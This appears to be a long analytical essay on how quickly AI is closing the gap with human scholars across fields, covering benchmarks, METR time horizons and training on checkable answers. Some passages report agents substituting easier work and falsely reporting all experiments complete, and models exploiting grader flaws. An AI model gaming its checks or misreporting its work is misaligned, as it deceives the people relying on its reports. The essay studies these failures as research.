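Choosing a worthwhile question is harder to test. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) told an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol to apply new technology to problems in society and let it choose the question. The agent completed five papers in five runs, and AI reviewers judged them at or near the standard of a workshop, a small meeting that is usually easier to get a paper into than a main conference.

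However, the agent's choice of questions depended heavily on its instructions. In one trial run, 7 of its 15 candidate questions concerned storage, caching and similar constraints, apparently because the instructions had limited its own storage. After Fujimura removed the restriction to computer science and suggested societal problems, 14 of 15 candidates were about such problems. A historian's surroundings also influence their interests, but rarely so directly. OpenAI's researchers likewise told the company that agents lack "research taste", though one had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

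AISI also reported that people had an advantage on tasks longer than a few hours. That is no longer true in general, since OpenAI's agents worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem. Staying on course is much harder when the goal is less precise. One of the two agents in the test by Kirgis and colleagues planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents submitted papers above the page limit and left more than half of their model budget unspent.

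Lee and colleagues found similar drift when they read the records of 64 runs. The agent replaced required work with something smaller or easier in 21 runs and checked its work too leniently in 58. Claude Fable 5, for instance, left four planned experiments out of its schedule, then wrote a checking program based on that schedule. The program reported that all 41 experiments were complete.

AI shows the least sign of progress in learning on the job. Some of AISI's experts thought AI could not do most intellectual work unless it kept learning after release. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro kept notes on a complex board game but failed to improve over 30 attempts. In the brain-recording project, GPT-5.6 Sol raised one measure of accuracy from 0.49 to 0.54 over six attempts, while three other systems ended almost where they had started. A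 doctoral student who learned so little from repeated failure would struggle to finish a degree, though these models are older than GPT-6 Astra.

### What reaches archives and journals

A fully AI-written paper first passed peer review in 2025, at a machine-learning workshop. The Japanese company Sakana AI had submitted three papers by its AI Scientist-v2 system. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it as agreed in advance. Fujimura points out that people had chosen which of the system's papers to submit. Fujimura's own study, by contrast, reported every run.

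Acceptance is also a noisy measure of quality. When the conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second review. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a study of 37 papers by autonomous systems, in which 10 passed an automated review and human reviewers found fabricated or unsupported claims in accepted work. In *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey of work up to June, Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) conclude that autonomous systems don't yet consistently meet the standards of leading conferences and journals.

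Meanwhile, producing papers has become very cheap. The same survey cites systems that can write a paper for about $15, and one system that wrote 100 papers in 228 hours. Submissions to arXiv, an online archive where researchers post papers before peer review, have been rising, and some of the new papers have little substance. In response, arXiv has capped the number of papers each person may submit.

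A limit on submissions per person doesn't stop the total from growing if more people submit. The total also doesn't measure how much of the research AI did, because a paper counts the same whether an autonomous agent produced it or a scientist used a model only to polish the English.

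## How fast the gaps have closed in different fields

Test scores, when the test stays fixed, are a better guide to how fast AI is catching up with scholars than the number of papers, which is a poor one. But comparing fields requires a unit of speed that means roughly the same thing in each.

### Units of speed

Percentage points mislead near the ends of a scale. A rise from 50% to 75% halves the number of mistakes. A rise from 90% to 97.5% is only 7.5 points, but it removes three quarters of them. Log-odds allow for this. If a system gets a share *p* of the questions right, its log-odds are

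ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)),

which is 0 at 50%, negative below that and positive above it. The first rise is worth 1.10 and the second 1.47, so the second is the larger improvement.

Another measure is the number of months between a test's release and the first AI score above its human baseline. It is easy to understand, but it depends on how far behind AI was at the start and on which people took the test.

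METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. A system's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the system should succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the tasks are, and the system usually finishes them several times faster than the expert.

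These units are related. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) uses a model in which a system with horizon *h*, on a task that takes people time *t*, has log-odds of success

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β* × log₂(*h*/*t*).

On METR's software tasks, *β* averaged about 0.6, so each doubling of the horizon adds about 0.6 to the log-odds of success on a task of any given length. The log-odds rise by about 1.0 a year if the horizon doubles every seven months, and by about 1.8 a year if it doubles every four months.

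### Scores on fixed tests

Few academic tests have both a useful human baseline and scores from several years. GPQA, the set of doctoral-level science questions, comes closest. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Its hardest level, Tier 4, has 50 research-level problems that can take experts weeks to solve, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) describes BusinessCaseBench, a set of 615 questions based on business-school cases.

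| Test | Human baseline | Earlier AI score | Latest AI score | Gain in log-odds | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 65% | 39%, late 2023 | 94.6%, August 2026 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| FrontierMath | 35%, by teams in a contest | 50%, March 2026 | 94%, September 2026 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | none | 13%, October 2025 | 88%, June 2026 | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| BixBench | none | 17%, 2025 | about 50%, 2026 | 1.6 | uncertain |
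| BusinessCaseBench | none | 63.9%, GPT-4 Turbo | 87.2%, GPT-5.4 | 1.3 | 0.7 |

The GPQA baseline comes from specialists with doctorates. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) note in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that it rises to 74% after discounting mistakes the specialists later recognised. OpenAI's o3 passed both the original and adjusted baselines with 87.7% in December 2024, about 13 months after the test appeared. AI scores rose by 2.4 in log-odds over those months and by only 0.9 over the next 20. The later scores are from the GPQA Diamond subset, on which experts average about 70%, so the two periods aren't perfectly comparable. Correcting for guessing on the four-option questions raises the early gain to about 3.1 and hardly changes the later one.

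Scores on FrontierMath rose much faster. On Tier 4, GPT-5 Pro scored 13% in October 2025 and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 31% in January 2026 (The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*). GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% in March. By June, Claude Fable 5 had scored 88%, while Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had been below 10% in early 2026 (The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*). The June scores are from a revised version of the test, which may explain some of the jump. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd gives 94% as the best FrontierMath score by September. He had predicted 32% for the end of the year.

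FrontierMath's human baseline is much weaker than GPQA's. In a contest, about 40 outstanding undergraduates and specialists worked in teams for four and a half hours, and between them solved 35% of the problems they received. They would surely have solved more with a month per problem.

The two scores on BixBench, the bioinformatics test, come from different sources (Stanford's AI Index and Rahman and colleagues), so the gain of 1.6 is a rough guess. Newer biology tests such as BenchBench-Protocol are more realistic but too recent to show a trend.

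Business is the slowest field in the table, and its progress has slowed further. Patel and colleagues gave the same questions to four OpenAI models spanning about two years, and a language model marked the answers against checklists based on instructors' solutions. Scores rose only 2.3 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The researchers expected smaller gains as scores approached the ceiling, but the share of answers that satisfied every item on the checklist rose only 1.1 points, to 47.6%, so the ceiling can't be the whole explanation. Claude Fable 5, which did so well on FrontierMath, scored 88.0% on the business cases with partial credit, about the same as the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 (88.4%).

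One possible reason is that some checklist items reflect what a particular instructor happened to emphasise, so no system would satisfy all of them. But taking the best of three models' answers to each question raised the score to 92.8%, so the models still had room to improve.

Margondai and colleagues find that when AI overtakes experts on a test, it typically goes from well below their level to at least matching it within one to two years. This figure leaves out tests on which AI hasn't overtaken experts, so it makes progress look faster than it is across all tests. But AI has since caught up on some tests that seemed to be exceptions. The paper lists ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar visual puzzles, among people's more durable advantages. People succeeded in 62% of their recorded attempts, while AI systems scored under 5% when the test appeared in 2025, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in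 November 2026.

### Task lengths

METR's time horizons cover a longer period than most test scores. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy Lee (2026) lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR (2026) estimates that the horizon doubled about every 196 days from 2019 to 2025.

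Recent progress is harder to measure because the best systems complete nearly all of the tasks. METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon between 5 and 66 hours. If its three-hour estimate for GPT-5 is right, the horizon doubled about every three months between the two models, using the central estimate for Opus 4.6. The doubling time is eight months using the low end of the range and less than six weeks using the high end. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its older set of tasks.

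Equal numbers of doublings may not represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 systems without assuming METR's straight-line relationship. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

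METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a consistent error in the human times could more than double or halve the horizons. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, because their times would make those tasks look easier than they are.

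METR's 2025 comparison is one of the few attempts to measure task lengths outside software.

| Type of task | Horizon in early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics contests and coding | roughly 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Self-driving | measured differently | about 20 months |

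Computer use was about two years behind but improving at a similar rate. Some of these figures rely on rough estimates of how long the tasks take people. For one mathematics contest, a METR researcher estimated the times from their own experience of taking it. On GPQA, the time a question takes people stopped predicting whether the best models would answer it correctly, so their horizons on that test mean little. None of the domains was in the humanities.

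*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes harder, more open-ended tasks that METR released in November 2026. Two of them require something like scholarly judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some other abilities were still improving exponentially. The judgement tasks don't yet have a history of scores, so they show a gap but not how fast it is closing.

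### Putting people and AI on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number. It gives each model an ability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, then finds the values that best fit the model

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a*(*C* − *D*).

The log-odds comparison above is imperfect because the same rise in ability produces a larger gain on a test with a steeper slope, such as one whose questions are all about equally hard. FrontierMath's annual gain is about eight times that of BusinessCaseBench, but AI hasn't necessarily learned mathematics eight times as fast as business.

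According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering. Models without such reasoning have gained 6 points a year. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee splits the index by field. GPT-6 Astra scores 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, a difference equal to about five months of progress at the recent rate if the two scales are comparable. Claude Fable 5.1 leads in software engineering with 167, so a company's priorities can affect which field appears to be ahead.

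The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added groups of people to the index as further test-takers. A model at the "domain expert" level on this scale matches experts' accuracy on closed-ended questions, which is much narrower than matching them at research. People also fit badly on a single scale, because one number can't reflect both their pattern of results and that of many models. Most people solve abstract visual puzzles easily but do no better than chance on GPQA, while many models have shown the opposite pattern.

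Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, instead use 18 separate scales for abilities and areas of knowledge. The level of a question depends on the share *s* of the world's population that could answer it:

level = −log_*B*(*s*).

With *B* = 10, a question that 1% of people could answer is at level 2, and one that 0.1% could answer is at level 3. The researchers estimate *B* separately for each scale so that a given level is equally rare on all of them. On these scales, current AI is further ahead in knowledge than in other abilities.

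Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so the researchers took results from school and cognitive tests and had a language model estimate how everyone else would have done. The method also reveals little about specialists, because the scales group together everything from level 5 up. If 40 people in the world can interpret a Ming tax register, a question that requires interpreting it is above level 8 with *B* = 10.

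Google DeepMind's proposal measures unevenness directly. Morris and colleagues express a model's score *x* on each task as a number of human standard deviations *σ* above or below the human average *μ*:

*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*.

They cap *z* at a limit such as 3 in either direction, so that one extreme score can't dominate. The list of *z* values is the model's jaggedness profile, and their standard deviation is its jaggedness index. On the mathematics contest and visual puzzles described earlier, Gemini 2.5 Pro has *z* values of 1.99 and −1.02, which give an index of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro has values of 2.29 and 0.47, which give a lower index of 0.91.

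A falling index can mean that a weak skill is catching up, as it did here, but it can also mean that scores are nearing a test's maximum. The contest has a maximum score of 15, so *z* can't exceed about 2.5. On the puzzles, *z* can't exceed about 1.6. A system with perfect scores on both would have an index of about 0.47 and appear slightly jagged.

### The order of fields depends on the test

AI can score lowest in mathematics on school examinations, although the table of test scores might suggest that mathematics is its best subject. *BLUEX v2* (Santos, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on written questions from the entrance examinations of two leading Brazilian universities. The models' average score was highest in philosophy (8.52 out of 10), followed by sociology and history, and lowest in mathematics (7.29), just below physics.

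Much of that gap comes from weak models. The weakest, a small Llama model, scored 54.5% in philosophy and 30.1% in mathematics. The strongest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 93.2% and 86.7%. In percentage points, the gap shrinks from 24.4 to 6.5, which looks like near-equality. In log-odds it falls only from 1.02 to 0.74, so relative to the mistakes still left to remove, the best model's mathematics is nearly as far behind as the worst model's. (These are partial-credit marks, so treating them as success rates is an approximation.)

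The marking probably favours the humanities. An essay that omits one of four expected points keeps three quarters of its marks, while an early slip in algebra can make every later step wrong. Models also received written descriptions of the diagrams instead of images, which may have made geometry harder. There were only 63 philosophy items, compared with 241 in mathematics.

At research level, the order of the fields looks very different. AI has proved theorems that generations of mathematicians had failed to prove, yet the best model in Gao and colleagues' test on imperial China earned only 28.1% of the marks that historians had set. These results are consistent with the Brazilian ones, because a system trained on thousands of explanations of a well-known philosopher's argument can easily explain it to an examiner, but doing so is little evidence of whether it could write a philosophy paper.

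Even within business, the ranking of fields depends on how answers are scored. With partial credit, average scores ranged from 80.1% in marketing and sales to 95.0% in business and government relations. When an answer had to satisfy the whole checklist, scores ranged from 25.8% in operations and service management to 82.5% in decision analysis. From GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.4, scores on numerical questions rose more than scores on other questions under partial credit (29.0 points against 20.8), but less under the stricter rule (30.4 against 36.2).

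Discipline was also a weak predictor of difficulty, explaining only 3.6% of the variation in scores between questions. Nearly half of the variation was between questions about the same case. A statement such as "AI is at 85% in finance" therefore hides differences within finance that are larger than those between finance and neighbouring fields.

### What distorts the scores

Contamination can make AI look more capable in a field than it is. Patel and colleagues found a likely example in finance, where models scored 85.9% on cases about real companies and 70.9% on cases about fictional ones. They suspect the models had read about the real companies in public filings and the press. The difference is 0.92 in log-odds, about two thirds of the progress OpenAI's models made on the whole test in two years. In most other disciplines with enough questions to compare, fictional cases were no harder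 than real ones.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems and solutions, so people worried about contamination there too. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares GPT-5.4 Pro's scores on those problems with its scores on problems whose solutions Epoch AI kept private. On the three easier tiers, the model solved 52% of the problems with solutions available to OpenAI and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the former and 55% of the latter. With so few problems, neither gap is strong evidence, but memorised answers would produce the opposite of the Tier 4 result.

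Saturated tests understate progress. Margondai and colleagues cite a finding that 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, have errors in the answer key. On such a test, a system that answered every question correctly and never matched a wrong key would score about 93.5%, and its log-odds would stay at 2.7 however much it improved. At a perfect score, log-odds become infinite and can't measure further progress. METR's older tasks have reached a similar point. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) notes that METR's horizons closely tracked Epoch's own index before the horizons saturated.

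Researchers respond by making harder tests, and how they choose the questions affects the rate of progress they later measure. Humanity's Last Exam, a broad academic test from 2025, used leading models to screen out questions they could already answer. This kind of screening can make scores rise later even if the models haven't improved. METR reports that on tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, and a test-maker keeps only the tasks it fails on its first attempt. The new test then contains all the tasks GPT-5 always fails and half of the mixed ones. GPT-5's score would be 0% on the first attempt and about 17% on a second.

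Harder tests can also make AI look weak in one of its strongest fields. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% on the open conjectures of FrontierMath Erdős at about the time the best score on the original FrontierMath reached 94%.

The largest distortion may come from fields with no suitable test. Most of the humanities have no research-level test that several generations of models have taken, so no one can calculate how fast the gap has closed. METR points out that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easier to train for, and that researchers may tend to build benchmarks where they expect progress soon. Self-driving, the only domain in METR's comparison measured without a benchmark, was also the slowest to improve.

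## Why progress is faster in some fields than in others

*Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) gives a common explanation for uneven progress, which is that AI has advanced fastest where checking is easy, formal and automated, as it is in mathematics and programming. The explanation depends on how companies train their models, because a task that a program can score easily is useful for training as well as testing.

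### Learning from checked answers

A language model first learns to imitate existing text by predicting it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2025), described reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards as the major new stage of training in 2025. Earlier rewards mostly reflected which answers people preferred. In 2024 remarks also quoted by Willison, Karpathy complained that such rewards favour answers that look good over answers that are right, and that models soon learn to exploit the difference.

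One round of training on checkable answers works like this:

1. The model receives a problem and writes several attempts, say eight.
2. A checker scores each attempt, for instance by comparing the final answer with a key or by running a program against tests.
3. The training software compares each score with the average for the group.
4. It adjusts the parameters so that attempts like the above-average ones become more likely and attempts like the below-average ones become less likely.

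A widely used version gives each attempt a group-relative score:

*A* = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose two of the eight attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right attempt gets a score of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. If all eight attempts are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, so every score is 0 and the model learns nothing.

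If the model solves a problem with probability *p*, a group of eight contains both right and wrong attempts with probability

1 − *p*⁸ − (1 − *p*)⁸.

This is about 90% when *p* is 0.25, 8% when it is 0.01 and 0.8% when it is 0.001. In the last case, the model needs about a thousand attempts to produce one group it can learn from.

Training therefore needs an easy, reliable way to check answers, and tasks that the model sometimes solves. According to *90% of human expertise is not verifiable*, an article from a company that supplies training tasks, AI developers often want tasks that a model solves in 10% to 70% of attempts, and an expert may spend 30 to 40 hours developing one. The company has an interest in making the work sound difficult, but the range it gives fits the formula. However, *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* reports that many hard problems stay unlearnable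 even when some attempts are correct.

The AI researcher Jason Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. A task suits training best when everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the results closely track quality, and solutions can be ranked instead of only passing or failing. A contest problem with an answer key has nearly all of these properties. A new diet is quick to propose but takes years to test. Historians may not even agree on what a good explanation of a riot looks like.

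### When the checker is wrong

Real checkers make mistakes. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of what these mistakes do to training. Let *f* be the share of wrong answers that a checker accepts and *g* the share of right answers that it rejects. If the mistakes are random, they weaken the training signal by a factor of

*J* = 1 − *f* − *g*.

Models can learn despite a lot of random error in their rewards. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which makes *J* about 0.2. A small Qwen model's score on a mathematics test still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. With half the rewards reversed, *J* is 0 and the model didn't learn. A Llama model collapsed with 30% of the rewards reversed.

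A checker's consistent mistakes can be far more harmful than inconsistent ones, because a model can learn to trigger them. On a set of arithmetic tasks, a model trained with a correct checker reached 85.6% accuracy. When the checker also accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%. A similar flaw that worked only half the time did no such damage, because exploiting it brought no advantage. Language models used as checkers often have flaws of this kind. In one training run, 94% of the model's answers became the words "Thought Process:", which the checker tended to accept.

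Checkers also err in different directions. When programs that compare answers with a key make mistakes, they mostly reject correct answers. They recognise 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35% to 58% in general science. Language models more often err by accepting wrong answers. GPT-5.5's results as a proof checker on VerifierBench give a *J* of about 0.52, which would be ample if its errors were random. But another checker in that study mostly repeated its mistakes when it was run again, so a model trained with such checkers might well learn to produce the kinds of bad proof they miss.

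This means that disagreement between graders may be less of an obstacle in the humanities than it seems. If law professors give erratic marks, training on their marks is slower but can still work. A shared bias toward polished prose would do more harm, because the model could learn to polish its prose without improving its scholarship. This is an extrapolation, though, because 44 of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model used Qwen models, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

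A checker can also work as designed and still measure the wrong thing. *What Broke & Why* (2026) rates this risk as low for mathematics answers but high for web searches, where a program can score every step without showing whether the search was good.

### Fields without answer keys

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers* that training with rule-based checkers doesn't naturally extend to chemistry, biology, law or economics. They instead reward reasoning that makes a known reference answer more probable. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) turn open questions into multiple-choice ones in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*. Both methods still need someone to supply a good answer, so they suit established knowledge better than new research.

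Another approach is to have a language model grade each answer against written criteria. A legal essay might earn credit for naming the right precedent and answering the strongest counterargument. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues that judging an answer is usually easier than writing one, because a judge doesn't have to search through a huge number of possible texts. A model can therefore learn from grades it gives itself. These grades raise the expected quality of an answer but can't guarantee that it is correct.

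In one medical study that Gupta and Joshi review, a weak grader wrongly gave credit for 10.3% of unmet criteria. As training went on, the answers earned credit for more criteria, but the undeserved share of this new credit rose from 39% to 65%. A stronger grader avoided that trend. Even so, judges who didn't use the criteria preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The trained model had learned to satisfy criteria that left out much of what makes a medical answer good, a problem that a more accurate grader can't fix.

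In some sciences, researchers can test an AI's answers with a simulator instead of relying on opinion. *SCIDESIGNBENCH* (van Dijk and Vrkic, 2026) collects 520 design tasks in 14 areas, from dosing schedules to optical coatings, and uses simulators to calculate how each design would perform. The best frontier model tested succeeded on 29% of a core set of tasks at the first try. Claude Opus 4.6's success rate rose from 24% to 76% after up to 20 rounds of feedback.

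van Dijk and Vrkic then used three of the simulators to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model. It first learned the format from worked examples, then practised with the group-relative method.

| Tasks solved | After examples | After simulator training |
|---|---|---|
| Improving a drug molecule's properties | 30% | 41% |
| Designing a dosing schedule | 24% | 36% |
| Molecular docking, all levels | 42% | 59% |
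| Molecular docking, hardest level | 0% | 0% |

In the docking tasks, the model has to change a molecule so that it binds more tightly to a protein. Training raised success on the easiest docking tasks from 60% to 88%, but the model never succeeded at the hardest level. It also earned rewards for tighter binding short of full success, so it should have had something to learn from even when every attempt failed. The hardest tasks may have been beyond such a small model.

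The simulators were simplified, and good results in them may not carry over to better simulators, let alone to laboratory experiments. A model can also exploit errors in simulators fitted to past data, although van Dijk and Vrkic saw no sign of this. They found that the method works best when the simulator is fast and reliable, designs can be written in symbols, and there are many different goals to practise on. Drug design often meets these conditions, but historians have no reliable simulator of events such as an eighteenth-century bread riot.

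When a simulator is too slow, a model that predicts results can replace it. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) does this for AI research, where testing one idea can mean training a whole model. A predictor uses records of real experiments to estimate how much each idea would help, and that estimate serves as the reward. This saves a great deal of computing, but the checker can again be exploited, because an idea that the predictor overrates can earn a high reward.

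Automated laboratories can run physical experiments, but slowly. Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف* describes one that made and measured 120 samples of a light-emitting material in 12 hours, or one every six minutes. Two of van Dijk and Vrkic's training runs took 800 steps with 32 attempts per goal, so each run needed at least 25,600 checks. That many docking calculations, run one after another at 5 to 10 seconds each, would take 1.5 to 3 days. The laboratory would need 107 days for the same number of samples, and few experiments are as quick as mixing droplets.

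Running experiments in parallel helps. GPT-5's search for a cheaper protein mixture involved more than 36,000 tests, though it used the results to choose further mixtures and not to train the model. Stored results can also be reused. The biotechnology firm Leash Biosciences has more than 44 billion measurements of how molecules interact with proteins, according to *ИИ-учёных будут обучать на 44 млрд результатов реальных экспериментов* (2026). Agents can "run" an experiment in its virtual laboratories by looking up the result, but only if someone has already done the test. They completed about 100,000 sequences of experiments in six weeks. They often chose unpromising experiments and didn't always change course when results contradicted them, so they still have much to learn from training.

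Training on such results seems to help. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) found that general language models chose better gene experiments when given earlier results, and that a system trained specifically to adapt to results did better still.

Laboratories also need to interpret their measurements correctly. In a 2023 paper, the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, reported making dozens of new materials within days. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* notes that the paper later needed a correction after outside researchers raised questions about it. A model trained on results like these would learn the laboratory's mistakes too.

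### Text, practice and company priorities

Progress in a field may also depend on how much people have written about it, not only on whether its answers can be checked. *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* argues that models get most of their ability from imitating text, and that reinforcement learning makes a comparatively small change that improves the skills companies care about. If so, the amount of writing on each subject would help explain why models scored higher in philosophy than in mathematics on Brazilian entrance exams, and why they struggled with details of imperial China. It can't explain their success in research mathematics, since people have written far less about four-dimensional spheres than about the First World War.

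Some knowledge barely appears in text. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a test with atomic-force microscopes, which map surfaces by touch. Models that answered questions about the field well weren't reliably competent at the laboratory work. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue more broadly that some mental abilities leave too little trace in recorded behaviour for models to learn them by imitation. Their examples include lifelong learning, memory of particular events, and abductive reasoning, which is inferring the best explanation from incomplete evidence.

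This fits AI's slow progress in learning on the job, which is a weakness in every field. It could also produce differences between fields, because a historian relies on abductive reasoning constantly, while someone proving a stated lemma needs less of it. But it is still a proposal, and Mineault and colleagues say that current benchmarks hardly measure these abilities.

Companies also choose which skills to train. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI Progress (Dec 2025)*, observes that companies buy practice environments for particular skills, such as using web browsers, working in Excel and building financial models. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro just one more RL scale* attributes part of the overall trend to companies shifting effort between areas as their priorities change. It will be a long time before companies give priority to a subject like Hittite grammar.

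However, commercial interest alone doesn't predict progress well. Businesses are among the AI companies' most important customers and few people pay for proofs in topology, yet scores on business cases rose much more slowly than scores on FrontierMath. How easily results can be checked probably affects companies' priorities too, since a company that wants visible progress has good reason to spend money where it can measure the results. This makes the effects of priorities and ease of checking hard to separate.

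### How well checkability explains the pattern

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to test the explanation in *MetaRSI / RSI2*. They counted 55 systems across 22 domains that improve themselves using feedback on their own work. They also rated how each domain checks its practical work, from 1 (running a program) to 5 (expert judgement with no correct answer). Domains with weaker checks tended to have fewer such systems (a rank correlation of −0.75), and 53 of the 55 were in domains rated 1 to 3. Economics, clinical decision-making, law, history and philosophy were all rated 5, although models scored 68% to 81% on tests of knowledge in those domains.

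This evidence shows where researchers have built self-improving systems, which isn't the same as where AI has improved fastest. The link between checkability and the number of systems is also partly built in, because such a system can't run without some kind of check. Tan and colleagues found that checkability still predicted the number of systems after controlling for the models' knowledge, while knowledge no longer significantly predicted it after controlling for checkability. But that comparison used only 17 domains, too few to show that one matters more than the other.

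*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, finds that most of this work is in areas where checks are weak. Progress can still be faster where checks are strong. Anyone can ask an agent to write a paper in a field with no reliable check, but it is much harder to use the result to improve the agent.

Comparing tasks within one field is a fairer test, since the amount of text and the commercial interest vary less, but the results are mixed. On business cases, OpenAI's models improved more on numerical questions than on others when partial answers earned credit, as the explanation predicts, but less on them when only complete answers counted. Checkable tasks can also be very hard, since OpenAI's agents succeed much less often at writing code that serves models than at monitoring training runs, even though programmers can test code by running it.

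Good writing is the most obvious exception. No program can check whether an explanation of contract law is helpful, yet law professors preferred AI answers to their colleagues' in three quarters of comparisons. Models more likely learned to write well by imitating the enormous amount of good prose in their training data than as a side effect of practice in mathematics, because *RLVR Training of LLMs Does Not Improve Thinking Ability for General QA* finds that such practice doesn't automatically improve answers to general questions. Training on human preferences probably helped too.

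*LLM verification* (Cunningham, 2025) distinguishes qualities of a text that depend on human judgement, which people can check easily, from those that depend on facts about the world, which can be difficult to check. A reader can tell within minutes whether an account of a riot is clear, but may need months in an archive to find out whether it is true. Models should therefore become good at clarity sooner than at accuracy about obscure events. The study of theories about inequality supports this. AI theories earned much higher ratings than human ones, but the average AI system's predictions were often only about as accurate as the average person's.

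Another objection is that some tasks look uncheckable only because early attempts are too poor to grade. Suppose a good research plan must meet ten independent requirements. A model that meets each one 60% of the time produces a plan that meets all ten about 0.6% of the time. At 80% per requirement, this rises to 11%, and at 95% to 60%. Someone who only checks whether plans meet all ten will see almost no progress for years, then a sudden leap.

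The same arithmetic affects training. If the checker only passes or fails whole plans, all eight attempts by the weakest model will usually fail, and it will learn nothing. A checker that counts how many requirements each plan meets gives the attempts different scores, so training can begin much earlier. Something like this may already be happening with research papers. In the study by Lee and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra's papers met most of the conditions specific to each project, but none met every condition.

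Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also reports that harder-to-measure abilities have improved along the same curve as the others. Claude's success rate on Anthropic staff's most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In another test, models suggested the next step, but only at moments when a researcher's own choice had turned out badly. The best model's suggestion beat the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Claude judged the results in both cases, and Anthropic acknowledges that large gaps remain in choosing goals. Still, this is some evidence that judgement can improve without an answer key, at least in a field where running the code eventually shows whether it works.

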